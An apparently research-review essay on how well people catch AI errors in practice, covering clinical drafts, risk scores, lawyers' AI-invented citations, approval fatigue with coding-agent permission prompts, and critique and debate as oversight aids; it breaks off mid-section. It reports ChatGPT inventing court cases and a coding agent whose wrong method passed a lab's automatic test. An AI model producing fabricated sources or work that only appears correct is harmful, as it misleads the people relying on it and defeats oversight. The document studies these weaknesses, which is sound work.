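Clinicians who signed AI-drafted discharge documents in a working emergency department missed 45 percent of the errors, even though they had a lot to lose. That is within the 30 to 70 percent range found in lab studies, where participants in most experiments lose a few cents at most when they miss an error. A common objection to the lab results is that these miss rates must be too high for real work, because professionals who could harm a patient or lose a licence will check more carefully. The emergency department result doesn't refute this objection, because the clinicians might have missed even more if nothing had depended on the documents.

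### What a bonus buys

Researchers often pay for accuracy to give participants something to lose. *Incentive-Tuning* (Kaur, Salimzadeh and Gadiraju, 2026) reviewed 97 studies, published up to 2023, in which crowdworkers made decisions with an AI system's help. Fifty-two of the studies mentioned a bonus, but only 12 discussed how pay might have affected the results. Very few varied the amount. One that did found that rewards affected how much people over-relied on the AI, while another found that the amount at stake made no difference to people's trust in a model, though it tried only a narrow range of amounts. In the film experiments by Marcoccia and colleagues, small payments only partly reduced the harm from wrong answers.

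Small payments may do little because a careful check costs participants more than it earns them. For a reviewer who cares only about money, a check is worth, on average,

value of a check = p × h × q × L

where p is the base rate of errors as the reviewer perceives it, h is the chance that the check finds an error the reviewer would otherwise have passed, q is the chance that someone traces a missed error back to the reviewer, and L is what the reviewer then loses.

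One experiment in the review paid five cents for a correct final prediction and deducted two for a wrong one, so L was seven cents. The researchers scored every answer, so q was 1. If half of the AI's predictions were wrong and a check found 60 percent of the errors, a check would be worth 2.1 cents. That would pay for about six seconds of checking by someone who could earn $12 an hour elsewhere.

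Now suppose a professional checks outputs of which 2 percent are faulty, and would lose $50,000 if someone traced a missed error to them. If one missed error in 100 is traced, a check that finds 60 percent of errors is worth $6. If one in 1,000 is traced, the check is worth 60 cents, far less than two minutes of the professional's time. In the second case, the professional has about 700,000 times as much to lose as the participant, but a check is worth only about 29 times as much. The delay from checking, by contrast, is certain, and a manager can see the queue growing the same afternoon.

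The formula leaves out conscience. Many professionals would check a patient's dose even if nobody could trace a mistake to them. But the formula does explain why high stakes for the patient don't automatically give the reviewer a strong incentive.

### Accountability for accuracy or for disagreeing

Accountability means expecting to have to justify one's decisions to someone. In a simulated flight task, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000) found less automation bias among people who were accountable for the accuracy of their decisions or for their overall performance. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) consider the effect of accountability important for experts in the public eye, such as elected judges.

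This supports the objection to lab studies, but only for reviewers who are accountable for being right. Many are accountable for something else. A reviewer whose manager tracks speed has a reason to hurry, and one who has to justify every rejection has a reason to approve.

### Child-welfare workers who saw wrong scores

De-Arteaga and colleagues studied a child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where accountability worked in this second way. Call workers there decide whether to "screen in" a report of possible abuse or neglect for investigation. In August 2016 the county introduced a tool that scores the risk in each call from 1 to 20, using public records about the family. If the predicted risk of a child's removal from home was high enough, the tool labelled the call a "mandatory screen-in". A worker could reject the label only with a supervisor's approval.

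The county later discovered that a technical fault had given the tool wrong data, often zeros in place of real entries. De-Arteaga and colleagues recalculated the scores and compared them with the ones workers had seen. Trained staff had used wrong scores to help make real decisions about children, which no experimenter could ethically have arranged.

| Calls | Share that workers screened in |
|---|---|
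| Correct data called for the label, before the tool existed | 58% |
| Correct data called for the label, after the tool arrived | 71% |
| Label on the screen | 66% |
| Label on the screen by mistake | 57% |

Workers rejected 34 percent of all the mandatory labels they saw and 43 percent of the mistaken ones, even though accepting a label was easier.

The workers seem to have been better at noticing scores that were too low. Among calls with a displayed score from 11 to 15, they screened in almost 60 percent of those that should have scored higher, compared with about 30 percent of the others. Among the cases investigated, the county accepted more than half of those scored too low for services, compared with 15 percent of the others. This is good evidence that the workers recognised real risks.

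The 57 percent in the table is not a miss rate. A label counted as mistaken if correct data would not have produced it, but the family might still have needed a visit. Workers screened in about 45 percent of all calls both before and after the tool arrived, so they would have investigated some of these families anyway. The study shows that workers followed wrong labels less often than right ones, but it doesn't provide an error rate comparable to those from the lab.

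### Information that the tool did not have

High stakes are one possible reason for this result, but the workers also had side information, meaning relevant facts that the AI system lacked or had wrong. They knew what the caller had said and could open the county's records, which contained the correct entries. De-Arteaga and colleagues call this access a key factor. They also note that the workers had learned to read the records before the tool existed, and question whether newer staff would do as well. The researchers could not test these explanations separately.

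Signal detection theory gives a reason to expect side information to matter. Suppose the output alone gives a reviewer a discriminability of d₁, and the side information alone would give d₂. If the two kinds of evidence are independent and the reviewer combines them ideally, then

d′ = √(d₁² + d₂²)

Combining a d₁ of 1 with a d₂ of 1.5 gives a d′ of 1.8. For a reviewer with a criterion of zero, this lowers the miss rate from 31 percent with d₁ alone to 18 percent. Motivation can make reviewers read the output more closely, but they need outside information to detect a wrong dose that looks exactly like a right one.

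The fault in Allegheny County was also unusually easy to correct, because the workers had access to the right data. When a tool has the right data but predicts badly, workers may have no better information to correct it with.

### A judge who saw the score in half the cases

A randomized trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, compared decisions with and without a tool over the same period, whereas the hotline study compared decisions before and after its tool arrived. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2025) analysed 1,891 cases from the trial in which a judge decided whether to release a newly arrested person on a signature bond, which requires no deposit, or to require cash bail. Every case had a recommendation based on the Public Safety Assessment, a risk score calculated from age and criminal history, but the judge saw the assessment in only a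 randomly chosen half of the cases.

The table gives the share of cases in which the judge's decision differed from the recommendation, calculated from the counts that Ben-Michael and colleagues report.

| Recommendation | Judge did not see it | Judge saw it |
|---|---|---|
| Cash bail | 57% | 48% |
| Signature bond | 15% | 11% |
| All cases | 30.1% | 24.5% |

The judge therefore overrode 24.5 percent of the recommendations. Most of these overrides probably reflect the judge's ordinary view of each case and not scrutiny of the tool, because the judge disagreed with even more of the recommendations when deciding without seeing them.

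It is hard to tell whether the overrides improved decisions, because nobody knows how a person who had to post cash bail would have behaved on a signature bond. Random assignment solves part of this problem. Count a decision as wrong if the judge grants a signature bond to someone who then offends, or requires cash bail from someone who would not have offended. Then

error rate = B + (G − R)

where B is the share of all arrested people who received a signature bond and offended, R is the share who received one and did not offend, and G is the share who would not have offended if they had received one. G is unknown, but random assignment makes it about the same in both groups, so it cancels out when one error rate is subtracted from the other.

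By this measure, seeing the recommendation made no significant difference to the judge's accuracy, whether the offence was a missed court date, a new crime or a new violent crime. A separate analysis found no evidence that seeing it helped the judge reject the wrong recommendations in particular. But following the tool every time would have led to more unnecessary cash bail, so the judge protected some people by departing from it.

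Vaccaro and colleagues found that people working with AI usually do worse than whichever of the two performs better alone. The Dane County result differs a little from this lab average. The judge there did better than the tool alone, and about as well with the tool as without it.

Wrong advice may still have done some harm. In the legal-verdict experiments in *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, participants judged less accurately if they received wrong AI support before deciding for themselves. The Dane County result averages over right and wrong recommendations, so benefits from the right ones could have offset harm from the wrong ones.

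The trial data are also interim and come from one county. Because the same judge decided cases with and without the tool, experience with it could have affected the decisions made without it. Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, note that an earlier test found no such effect but may have been too weak to detect one. Still, the result fits the wider literature. Dyevre (2026), in *Man and Machine*, concludes that AI aids have so far had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions.

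### Lawyers who cite cases that do not exist

Lawyers who use AI to write court documents have obvious reasons to check them. In *Mata v. Avianca*, a 2023 case in New York, two lawyers filed a document that cited at least six court decisions that ChatGPT had invented. *AI Hallucination Cases*, Charlotin's database of such incidents, reports that they first stood by the decisions and submitted copies of them, which ChatGPT had also written. The judge fined the lawyers and their firm $5,000. Law360's *AI Mishap Has Judge Questioning 'Our Collective Character'* reports a heavier penalty, in which a federal judge barred a California attorney from representing the plaintiffs in a case and ordered him to pay up to $10,000 of the other side's costs.

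Invented cases are also much easier to check for than most AI errors. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) describes a free tool that takes a citation and finds the case, if there is one. Missed errors are relatively easy to trace, because the lawyer's name is on the document and the opponent has a strong incentive to look for mistakes. Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* reports that opposing lawyers often find the fake cases. In the formula for the value of a check, L is large and q is much higher than for a typical clinical note.

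Lawyers still file invented citations. A database of hallucinations in legal filings contained 2,334 cases by 23 November 2026, according to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026), up from 486 in October 2025 (Cronkite News, 2025). Most of the cases involve people who represent themselves, but Hicks counts more than 800 that involve licensed lawyers.

These totals have no denominator. The database mainly covers cases in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on invented material, so the number for lawyers is roughly

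recorded cases = AI-assisted filings × share of drafts with invented material × miss rate × share of escaped errors that enter the database

Suppose lawyers file a million AI-assisted documents, 2 percent of the drafts cite an invented case, lawyers miss 8 percent of these faulty drafts, and half of the missed errors enter the database. The database would then have 800 entries. It would also have 800 if there were only 100,000 AI-assisted documents and lawyers missed 80 percent of the faulty drafts. So we can't tell from the count whether lawyers are much better than crowdworkers at catching such errors or somewhat worse.

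Clio's *AI Hallucinations in Legal Filings*, a guide from a legal software company, compares the cases with roughly 200 million court filings. This makes the rate look tiny, but Clio acknowledges that many of those filings involved no AI and that some invented citations go unnoticed. The final term in the formula is probably small for some courts. The Volokh Conspiracy's *11 Court Opinions in the Last 30 Days Mention AI-Hallucinated Material* (2025) notes that most American cases are in state trial courts, whose opinions rarely reach the legal database Westlaw.

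Recorded cases fell during 2026, from 462 in the first quarter to 376 in the third. Charlotin told Robert that this was largely due to better AI models and tools. If so, there were fewer invented citations to catch, and lawyers may not have become more careful. Some errors may also have become harder to notice. When an AI system cites a real case for a point that the case doesn't support, the reviewer has to read the decision to find the mistake.

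High stakes can fail to improve checking when the reviewer doesn't expect an error. If a lawyer believes that ChatGPT looks up real cases, the perceived probability of an error, p, is close to zero, so a check seems to have almost no value, however large the penalty. That belief was a plausible excuse in 2023, but it is much weaker after three years of publicity, and weaker still for a lawyer who has already been caught. Masnick's *ai hallucinations* describes lawyers for an American campaign group who were caught citing fake cases in 2026 and then filed a corrected brief containing more fake cases.

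In *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case*, Brinsa (2026) describes a Delaware lawyer who learned that quotations in his filing did not exist. He removed the quotation marks but left the inaccurate account of the cases in place. He chaired his firm's AI subcommittee, and the firm had trained more than 200 employees. The court ordered him to pay $2,500. Such stories are a biased sample, because properly corrected briefs don't make the news. But this one shows that a lawyer with training, a clear warning and the prospect of a personal penalty can still fail to do a simple check.

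### Four advantages that professionals may have

The claim that professionals should check better because more is at stake combines motivation, legal responsibility, expertise and side information. A professional may have all four when a crowdworker has none, but the evidence that they improve checking is stronger for some than for others.

Motivation probably matters, but the evidence comes from experiments, in which accountability for accuracy reduced automation bias and payments had mixed effects. None of the field studies varied the stakes for reviewers, so they can't show how much worse the screeners or the judge would have done with less to lose. The court filings show only that high stakes don't guarantee careful checking.

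Legal responsibility for errors improves checking only if reviewers think there may be an error and expect someone to hold them to account. Liu, Stammbach and Henderson found in *Who Checks the Citations?* (2026) that courts had increased penalties because lighter ones did not deter people. When filers don't check their citations, opposing lawyers and judges have to do it. Florida has since changed its rules to require filers to verify that the authorities they cite "exist and are accurately cited", according to UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026). The rule makes the duty explicit but gives filers no new way to carry it out.

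Expertise helps, though less reliably than the objection assumes. More experienced radiologists were better at resisting wrong AI suggestions, but the rarity of targets in visual search affected professionals no less than novices. The court cases are poor evidence about expertise. *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (Lee, 2026) classes 64 percent of its 100 confirmed or suspected incidents as involving people without a lawyer and 18 percent as involving lawyers. Lee warns that these figures don't establish comparative error rates. If people without a lawyer had filed four times as many AI-assisted documents as lawyers, their rate of recorded incidents per document would be slightly lower.

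Side information has the best support of the four. The hotline workers overrode wrong scores when they had correct records. In the mammography experiment with earlier images, the same radiologists read better with more information, although their expertise and stakes had not changed. People who represent themselves in court have a strong personal interest in the result and are responsible for what they file, but Liu and colleagues point out that they lack commercial legal databases and often don't know that AI can invent cases.

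Side information can't help reviewers who don't consult it, like the lawyers who had easy access to case records but didn't check them. Its effect on real decisions is also hard to measure, because researchers rarely know everything the reviewer knew. A second randomized trial of the Public Safety Assessment, in Utah, may help. *Triage Score* (2026) analyses it using all the information available to the judges, including the written grounds for each arrest. Researchers could use such data to test whether judges' overrides are better when those written grounds contain information that the score leaves out.

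## What do time pressure and repeated approval do to checking?

Side information helps only reviewers who have time to consult it. Reviewers at work are often in a hurry and may have made the same kind of decision a hundred times that day. Haste and repetition can harm checking in three ways. Reviewers may have too little time for each item, even when they are rested. They may tire during a session and give the fiftieth item less attention than the first. Over weeks, they may also form a habit of approving outputs with hardly a glance, which a night's rest won't undo.

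An hour-long experiment can show the effect of too little time quite well, because the experimenter sets the time limit. It can show some fatigue if the task has enough items, though an hour is much shorter than a work shift. It can show, at most, a habit beginning to form.

### Deciding against a clock

Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues (2023), in *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure*, gave online participants logic puzzles in which they used a set of rules to choose a medicine for a sick alien. An AI recommended the best medicine 60 percent of the time, a second-best one 20 percent of the time and a wrong one 20 percent of the time. In the main experiment, 316 people worked for 20 minutes. Half saw a clock for the session and a 60-second countdown for each puzzle. The countdown turned red when it ran out, but participants could keep working on the puzzle.

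The table shows each result first without the clocks and then with them. A second-best medicine counts as half right for accuracy. The last column shows the share of second-best and wrong recommendations that people followed.

| What participants saw | Seconds per puzzle | Accuracy | Bad recommendations followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 86 → 44 | 66% → 51% | – |
| AI's answer from the start | 76 → 41 | 77% → 74% | 41% → 59% |
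| AI's answer after giving their own | 79 → 55 | 79% → 76% | 36% → 44% |

With the clocks, people who saw the AI's answer from the start nearly halved their time and lost only three points of accuracy, but they followed far more of the bad recommendations. Accuracy held up because most recommendations were good. At these speeds, a participant working for 20 minutes without the clocks finishes about 16 puzzles and follows about 3 bad recommendations, compared with about 29 puzzles and 7 bad recommendations with the clocks. An employer who looked only at speed and average accuracy would conclude that the clocks worked very well.

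Time pressure can increase or reduce reliance on AI. Swaroop and colleagues cite an experiment by Cao and colleagues in which people answered first, then saw the AI's answer and could revise their own. Giving them less time for the second step usually made them rely on the AI less. Both effects make sense if people in a hurry tend to keep the answer they already have, which is the AI's answer when a physician opens an AI-drafted note.

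Experts doing a familiar task also relied slightly more on the AI under time pressure. Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, asked 28 people who work in pathology, 25 of them pathologists, to estimate what percentage of the cells in a tissue image were tumour cells. They judged 20 images alone and, after a two-week break, judged the same images with an AI's estimate on the screen. Each time, they had a ten-second countdown for half of the images. The researchers scored reliance from 0, for people who kept their earlier estimate, to 1, for people who adopted the AI's. It averaged 0.48 without the countdown and 0.54 with it, a statistically significant rise.

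The countdown did not make the experts abandon correct judgments more often. An estimate counted as correct if it fell on the right side of 25 percent, the minimum for one kind of genetic test. Experts followed a wrong AI estimate from the right side of this threshold to the wrong side in 19 of 280 judgments (about 7 percent) with the countdown and the same number without it. In these cases, their estimates were off by an average of 28 percentage points with the countdown and 19 without it, but 19 cases per condition are too few for a firm conclusion.

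The 7 percent is a share of all the judgments, including those in which the AI was right, so it is not a miss rate. Some of it is probably ordinary inconsistency, like that of the Australian mammography readers, but the study couldn't measure how much because no group reread the images without AI.

Rosbach and colleagues point out that time pressure in a clinic usually comes from the number of cases, not from a countdown. A pathologist with 60 slides to read before lunch can spend ten seconds on an easy one and five minutes on a hard one, which a fixed limit per slide prevents. But the pathologist may also tire over the morning and feel constant pressure to move on to the next slide. Countdown experiments, like the study that gave residents three minutes to edit each hospital summary, could therefore overstate or understate the harm from long queues, such as the review queues at software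 firms.

### The fiftieth prompt

Coding agents are a good way to study repeated approval because many ask for permission before they act. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a study in which 1,053 paid professional testers used the company's coding agent in an environment set up for the study. Once per session, the researchers replaced the text of a permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which never ran. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what.

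Of the participants, 143 (13.6 percent) refused the dangerous command. The miss rate of 86 percent is well above the 30 to 70 percent in other lab studies, perhaps because nobody had asked these participants to look for errors. The refusal rate fell from about 17 percent for dangerous commands early in a session to about 5 percent for those that came after 50 or more prompts.

Fatigue may explain the fall from 17 to 5 percent, but there are other possible causes. After 50 harmless prompts, a tester has good reason to think that dangerous ones are rare, and people who search for rare targets become reluctant to report them. A rest break should help a tired tester but would do little for one who has learned to expect harmless prompts. The testers who reached 50 prompts may also have been the ones who clicked through them fastest, and Anthropic doesn't report whether it randomized when in the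 session the command appeared.

Fatigue can't be the main problem here, because the testers approved about 83 percent of the dangerous commands even when they were fresh. The result needs some caution as evidence about working developers, because the testers had no project of their own to lose and Anthropic published the figures to argue for replacing most prompts with an automated check.

Habits can begin to form within an hour. In their first experiment, Swaroop and colleagues switched the clocks on and off every five minutes for 159 people. Participants who started without clocks worked slowly at first, but after a block with clocks, they kept up much of that faster pace without them. Because of this carryover, Swaroop and colleagues had to use separate groups in the second experiment. A busy month might similarly change how a reviewer works in a later quiet one, but the experiment can't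 show how long such a change lasts.

### Why a short trial may give the wrong answer about long use

The effect of an AI system on a person's decisions can change as the person gets used to it. Wang and Baiocchi split the effect after some period of use into two parts:

τ = δ + Δ

Here δ is the immediate effect of getting the AI's help for the first time. Δ is the habituation effect, the difference between someone who has had the help all along and someone who gets it for the first time on the same date. Their sum, τ, is the effect that an organisation that has adopted the system will experience.

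Suppose physicians make the right decision in 75 percent of cases without AI, 85 percent on their first day with it and 78 percent after six months, because they have stopped checking its advice. Then the initial effect δ is 10 points, the later change Δ is −7 and the effect after six months τ is 3. A one-day experiment would measure the initial gain but not the later decline. Physicians might instead do worse at first because the system confuses them, and better once they have learned where it fails. A short experiment would then make the system look worse than it is.

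Running the trial for longer doesn't fully solve the problem if chance decides, case by case, whether the AI's advice appears. Everyone in such a trial gets used to the AI, but less than they would if they saw its advice every time. Wang and Baiocchi worked out the resulting error for three simple models of behaviour, in which people grow more trusting, grow tired of false alerts or learn when to trust the system. In all three, a long trial ends up measuring

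δ + p × Δ

where p is the share of cases in which the advice appears. With p at one half, the trial in the example would report a benefit of 6.5 points, more than twice the true 3. The Dane County trial, in which a judge saw a risk assessment in half of the cases, had this kind of design. Its finding of no significant difference therefore may not hold for a judge who sees the assessment every day for years.

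These results come from mathematical models and simulations, so they show how a trial can mislead, not how much real trials have misled. Wang and Baiocchi reviewed 274 randomised trials of algorithmic assistance and found that only 51 dealt with the possibility that behaviour changes with exposure. They recommend staggering when people start using the system and when some of them stop. Researchers can then compare newcomers with long-term users in the same week, and test whether people who lose the system have become worse at working without it.

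### Medication alerts

Software that warns doctors about risky prescriptions provides older evidence from real work. The doctor can change the prescription or override the alert. Poly, Islam and colleagues (2020) note in *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* that many studies have found frequent overrides. Researchers often attribute this to alert fatigue, in which people stop paying attention to alerts because they see so many.

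*Understanding physicians' behavior toward alerts about nephrotoxic medications in outpatients* covers three years of alerts about drugs that could be unsafe for patients with poor kidney function. Prescribers overrode 78.2 percent of 4,120 such alerts. The researchers reviewed the medical records for 289 of the overrides and judged only 29.4 percent appropriate, such as when a patient's test result had dipped only briefly. If those 289 were typical, prescribers wrongly overrode about 55 percent of all the alerts.

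*Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians’ Responses* supports the opposite conclusion. Researchers reviewed 382 cases, about half of them overrides, involving 20 medications whose alerts doctors often overrode. Only 7.3 percent of the alerts were clinically relevant, so a doctor who ignored every one would have been right about 93 percent of the time. The share of relevant alerts is probably higher in general, because the researchers picked these medications expecting their alerts to be poor. Still, whether frequent overriding is mostly right or mostly wrong can depend on the set of alerts.

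The kidney study also has some evidence on repetition. The 40 prescribers who received more than 20 alerts each overrode 90.5 percent of them, while the others overrode 70 percent on average. Habit could explain this, but so could a difference in patients. A prescriber who treats many people with kidney disease will get many alerts about risks they have already considered. The reviewers judged the heaviest overriders' decisions appropriate slightly less often than those of other prescribers, which fits habit a little better. But the study compared different prescribers, so it can't show that any of them changed their behavior.

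Careless doctors override alerts but accept AI drafts, and careless developers approve agents' commands. In each case, the careless response lets the person get on with their work. Repetition may therefore make people quicker to choose whichever response ends the interruption, without increasing their trust in machines.

### Approving what an agent does

Developers who use coding agents get far more practice at approving actions than any experiment provides. Claude Code users spend an average of 20 hours a week with it, according to Anthropic, and can face dozens or hundreds of permission prompts a day. Testers did worst after 50 prompts, a number that a developer could reach in a morning.

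Anthropic reported in August 2026 that users approve 97 percent of these prompts, and it thinks many of them click by reflex. That may be true, but most commands are harmless and deserve approval, so a careful reviewer would also reject few of them. A low rejection rate, like a low override rate, therefore can't show on its own whether reviewers are paying attention.

More tellingly, users reject 39 percent of the plans that Claude Code presents before starting a task. The same people who approve single commands with little scrutiny often reject plans, so they haven't stopped exercising judgment altogether. Plans are also easier to judge because they describe what the agent intends to do in terms the user cares about. But some users probably reject a plan because they have changed their minds about what they want, which doesn't show that they found an error.

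Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined how supervision changes with experience, using data from late 2025 and early 2026. At that time, Claude Code asked for approval of each action by default. People with fewer than 50 sessions let it run without any approval in about 20 percent of sessions, and people with around 750 sessions did so in more than 40 percent. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 percent of turns (a turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it stops), compared with 5 percent for people with about ten sessions.

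Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy. New users approve each step and so rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. But *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, The Decoder's news report on the study, described experienced users as not intervening much more often.

Interruptions would rise somewhat even if nobody became more watchful, because users who turn off approval prompts can no longer stop the agent by refusing one and have to interrupt it instead. Suppose users interrupt 1 percent of turns in sessions with prompts and 21 percent in sessions without them, whatever their experience. Moving from 20 to 40 percent of sessions without prompts would then raise the overall rate from 5 to 9 percent, which is the entire increase. A gap that wide seems unlikely, so turning off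 prompts probably explains only part of the rise, but Anthropic's published averages don't show how much.

The comparison also involves different people. The data cover users who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions by publication in February had averaged about five a day. Such heavy users may have been more confident, or more willing to take risks, from the start.

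Users sometimes interrupt an agent for reasons other than catching an error. The most common reason, in 32 percent of cases, was to supply missing technical context or a correction. In 17 percent the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in 7 percent the user already had enough help to continue alone. Anthropic had its own model, Claude, sort the interruptions into these groups, and privacy rules prevented staff from reading the conversations to check the sorting.

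### Errors that neither approvals nor interruptions would catch

Users can step in when something goes wrong only if they can tell that it has. Passi and Singh (2026), in *The Oversight Fallacy*, a report for the research institute Data & Society, observed a computational biology lab testing coding agents on its ordinary work. One task was to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a light on and with it off. The correct method was to calculate an average for each fly and then average across the flies. The agent instead used one fly to represent the whole group. By luck, this fly was close to the average, so the answer passed the lab's automatic test, and the team found the mistake only when they went through the agent's steps.

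Another task was to label the moments when a fly's leg was on the ground. Ryo, the lead researcher, explained that an agent could put every label one video frame off by moving data between a programming language that counts from zero and another that starts at one. The program would run without errors, and the graph would still look plausible.

The lab's team reviewed the agents' work after each run rather than live, so these cases do not show how attentively people approve actions. They do show that attention may not be enough. In the fly task, a user approving each command would have seen ordinary requests to read a file and run a script, none of them dangerous, and a user watching for trouble would have seen smooth progress. Either could have caught the mistake by reading the code closely, but that takes the time the agent is supposed to save. Passi and Singh cite an example in which five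 cooperating agents exchanged 90 messages, totaling 7,230 words, to answer one geography question. Reading them at 240 words a minute would take half an hour.

Ryo had a faster way to check some of the work. A walking fly's left and right legs alternate, so he plotted the positions of both and looked for two waves moving in opposite directions. If they didn't alternate, something had gone wrong earlier in the analysis. This check takes seconds, but he could devise it only because he knew how flies walk. It would also miss the labels that were one frame out of place, because the waves would look the same.

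### Declining attention or sensible delegation?

Frequent approval could mean that people have stopped paying attention, or that they sensibly no longer check every step and focus on the ones that matter. Such delegation could be sensible because most steps don't matter much. Anthropic estimated that only 0.8 percent of the actions agents took through its service for outside software developers were irreversible. A developer who can undo a bad edit in seconds loses little by letting the agent make it, and one who reads every command may have no energy left to check the plan or the finished code. The high rejection rate for plans fits this explanation.

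The argument that users' attention declines rests mostly on the test with dangerous commands. Users who delegate sensibly would approve harmless commands without checking them and stop at dangerous ones, but the testers stopped at very few of the dangerous ones. This is good evidence that prompting for every action is a weak safeguard, but much weaker evidence that experienced users have become careless, since the testers may have had little experience with the tool and nothing of their own at risk.

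The two accounts can both be right about the same person. A developer might delegate sensibly for months, and in doing so lose the habit of reading the few prompts that still appear. Companies that run agents could find out how often this happens, because the two accounts predict different things:

| What to measure | If attention is declining | If users are delegating sensibly |
|---|---|---|
| Time spent on a prompt | Equally short for safe and dangerous commands | Short for safe commands, longer for dangerous ones |
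| When users interrupt | About as often during good work as during bad | Mostly during bad work, and before it does damage |
| Where users turn prompts off | Everywhere | Mainly where they can undo mistakes |
| Serious errors that escape, for tasks of similar difficulty | More as the same user gains experience | No more, or fewer |

The last row would be the most informative, but also the hardest to measure, because someone has to follow the same users over time and find the errors they missed. Anthropic's internal figures come closest. Between August and December 2025, interventions by its staff fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session, while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. Fewer interventions were probably appropriate if the agent needed less correction, but the success rate doesn't count serious errors in work that users believed had succeeded.

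## Does help from a second AI work as well on the job as in experiments?

Ryo could check some of the agent's work in seconds because he knew how flies walk. A reviewer without such knowledge might get help from a second AI system that points out mistakes in the first one's output. This is one of the main ideas in scalable oversight research, which studies how people can supervise AI systems more capable than themselves.

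In critique, the simplest method, an AI lists the faults it sees in an output, and a person decides which are real. In debate, two AIs argue for opposite answers and a person picks the winner. Critique should work if people can recognise a fault more easily than they can find it, and debate should work if lying is harder than refuting a lie.

Much of this research aims to produce better ratings for training AI models. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), for example, tests debate mainly as a way to label training data rather than to help people. According to *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026), there is no documented case of a leading AI company using scalable oversight methods in production. But many software companies use AI code reviewers, which work much like the critics in experiments.

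### Critiques of faulty code

In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) trained a version of GPT-4 to criticise code that ChatGPT had written. They paid contractors to hide subtle bugs in the code, then compared the model's critiques with those of other contractors, who had a median of five years' Python experience. These contractors could run the code and typically spent about 50 minutes on each critique. The model caught substantially more of the hidden bugs than they did.

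A second test used mistakes that ChatGPT had made by itself and that a contractor had already noticed. Contractors who started from the model's critique wrote more comprehensive critiques than those without it, and they reported fewer imaginary bugs than the model did alone. But their critiques were no more comprehensive than the model's. They often deleted its comments and less often added new ones, so the model seems to have found most of the mistakes, while the contractors mainly removed false alarms.

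All the code in both tests contained a known bug, but at work a critic also comments on correct code. If it raises one imaginary problem per change and only one change in 20 is faulty, reviewers will read at least 20 false warnings for every real one, and they may stop reading the warnings.

McAleese and colleagues also tried the critic on real training data at OpenAI, using answers that a contractor had rated "flawless". When the critic reported a problem, a contractor reviewed the answer again with the critique. In 24 percent of these cases, the contractor agreed that the critique had found a problem serious enough to lower the rating substantially. Without critiques, a second contractor rated "flawless" answers that poorly only 6 percent of the time. The gap probably exaggerates the benefit of reading a critique, because the 24 percent covers only answers the critic had flagged. Still,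 the critic directed people to errors that an earlier reviewer had missed.

### Debates before a human judge

In two early experiments from 2022, short debates did not help people answer hard reading-comprehension questions (cited in Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026, *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*).

Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, had more success with longer debates. They recruited 19 people, most of them university debaters, and ran 413 sessions. The judge chose between two answers to a question about a science-fiction story without reading the story. The debaters could read it and show the judge short quotations, which the software marked as genuine. In other sessions, known as consultancy, the judge questioned a single adviser, who had a 50 percent chance of having to argue for the wrong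 answer.

*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) used similar questions with AI debaters and 21 judges, selected from 30 after a training phase. People who saw only the question and the two answers were right 60 percent of the time. Later experiments did not use a hidden story. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) used claims about COVID-19. Carro and colleagues used claims about little-known technologies, with Claude Opus 4.5 arguing both sides.

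| Experiment | Correct with one adviser | Correct after a debate |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden story, people arguing (2023) | 74% | 84% |
| Hidden story, GPT-4 arguing (2023) | 80% | 78% |
| Hidden story, AI arguing (2024) | 78% | 88% |
| COVID-19 claims, AI arguing (2025) | 60% | 70% |
| Little-known technologies, AI arguing (2026) | 49% | 58% |

Debate was about ten points ahead in four of the five comparisons. The exception was GPT-4 in 2023, which argued so poorly for wrong answers that judges often noticed they were wrong even without an opponent.

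The 2026 result is the most relevant to current models, but it is less certain than it looks. Only about 90 of the 507 participants were in the main debate group. That group chose the right statement 41 percent of the time before the debate, which is worse than guessing, so part of the rise to 58 percent may be regression to the mean. Three other groups that read debates started at about 50 percent accuracy and improved by 4 to 11 points, but none of these gains was statistically significant. Since all four groups improved, debate probably helped, but by less than the main group's 16 points.

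Judges in these experiments also paid closer attention than a busy reviewer might. In the study by Michael and colleagues, judges competed for places on a leaderboard and decided when to end each session. Even so, in 38 percent of the debates they judged wrongly, they had overlooked a clear argument from the honest side, and in 25 percent they had stopped after a single round.

At work, a person usually decides whether to accept one AI's answer. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) likens this to consultancy. The ten-point gain from adding an opposing AI may not carry over to the job, because the adviser in these experiments argues for the wrong answer half the time by design, while deployed systems are usually right far more often. On the technology claims, Claude Sonnet 4, a weaker model than the debaters, chose the right statement about 85 percent of the time without a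 debate. People who judged a debate would have done much better by accepting that model's answer. Researchers designed debate for a harder situation, in which nobody can trust the AI to give its best answer, so the results provide little evidence about how much a second AI helps people catch honest mistakes.

### When people know that the AI is usually right

*Confirmation bias*, by Gabriel Recchia and colleagues, tested assistance in a situation closer to ordinary work. The AI gave its own answers, and three-quarters of them were right. Participants knew it was usually but not always correct.

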